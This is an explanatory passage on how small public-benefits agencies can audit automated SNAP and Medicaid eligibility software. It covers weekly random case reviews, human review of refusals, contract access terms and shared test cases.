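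Ho and colleagues share some of her concern. If only AI has to prove its accuracy, agencies will have a reason to keep human systems that nobody has measured, even bad ones like Missouri's. They would let agencies run small pilots without a full evaluation first, as long as claimants have a fallback. Agencies could measure their staff's accuracy during the pilot. They also put more weight on continuous monitoring than on tests before launch.

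Checking ten cases a week seems the best way to keep safeguards from becoming barriers. It doesn't hold anything up, and it produces evidence that staff can use to argue against pointless requirements. Requiring several officials' approval before anything can start is likely to cause a long delay. Some testing before launch is still necessary when software can refuse people, because a family shouldn't have to go without food for an agency to discover a fault.

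### What a small agency should do first

Small agencies have a particular problem with sampling, because the number of cases they need barely falls with the size of the caseload. An office with 5,000 cases a year would still have to check about 740 of them to estimate a 10 percent error rate to within two points. It can't afford every measure, so it should probably take them in this order:

1. Get access to the rules, logs and data into the contract, along with the right to stop using the software. These terms are much harder to obtain after signing.
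2. Have people review every refusal or reduction, and keep enough trained staff to process urgent claims if the software has to go.
3. Put the facts and the rule in every notice, so that claimants can catch mistakes that the office has no time to look for.
4. Decide ten random cases a week again, without looking at the software's result.
5. Collect test cases for unusual situations, starting with any that have already gone wrong.

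The weekly cases would take about five hours. Over a year, there would be 520 cases, enough to estimate a 10 percent error rate to within about two and a half percentage points. If all the caseworkers take turns, they would also get regular practice at deciding cases unaided, so the office wouldn't have to pay for that practice separately.

The office can leave planted errors for later, because the weekly cases will reveal some of the mistakes that caseworkers approved. It also shouldn't try to write all its own code and tests. Much of SNAP and Medicaid law is the same across the country, so states could share test cases and add their own variations. Mello and Nagireddy propose a federal website that compares products on performance and price, which would spare each office from evaluating every vendor itself. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Offers Guides for Responsible AI Use in Medicaid Eligibility*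 describes standalone advice from the Coalition for Health AI, with separate recommendations for different roles. A small office could start with this advice, but someone who knows the state's exceptions would still need to write the first test.
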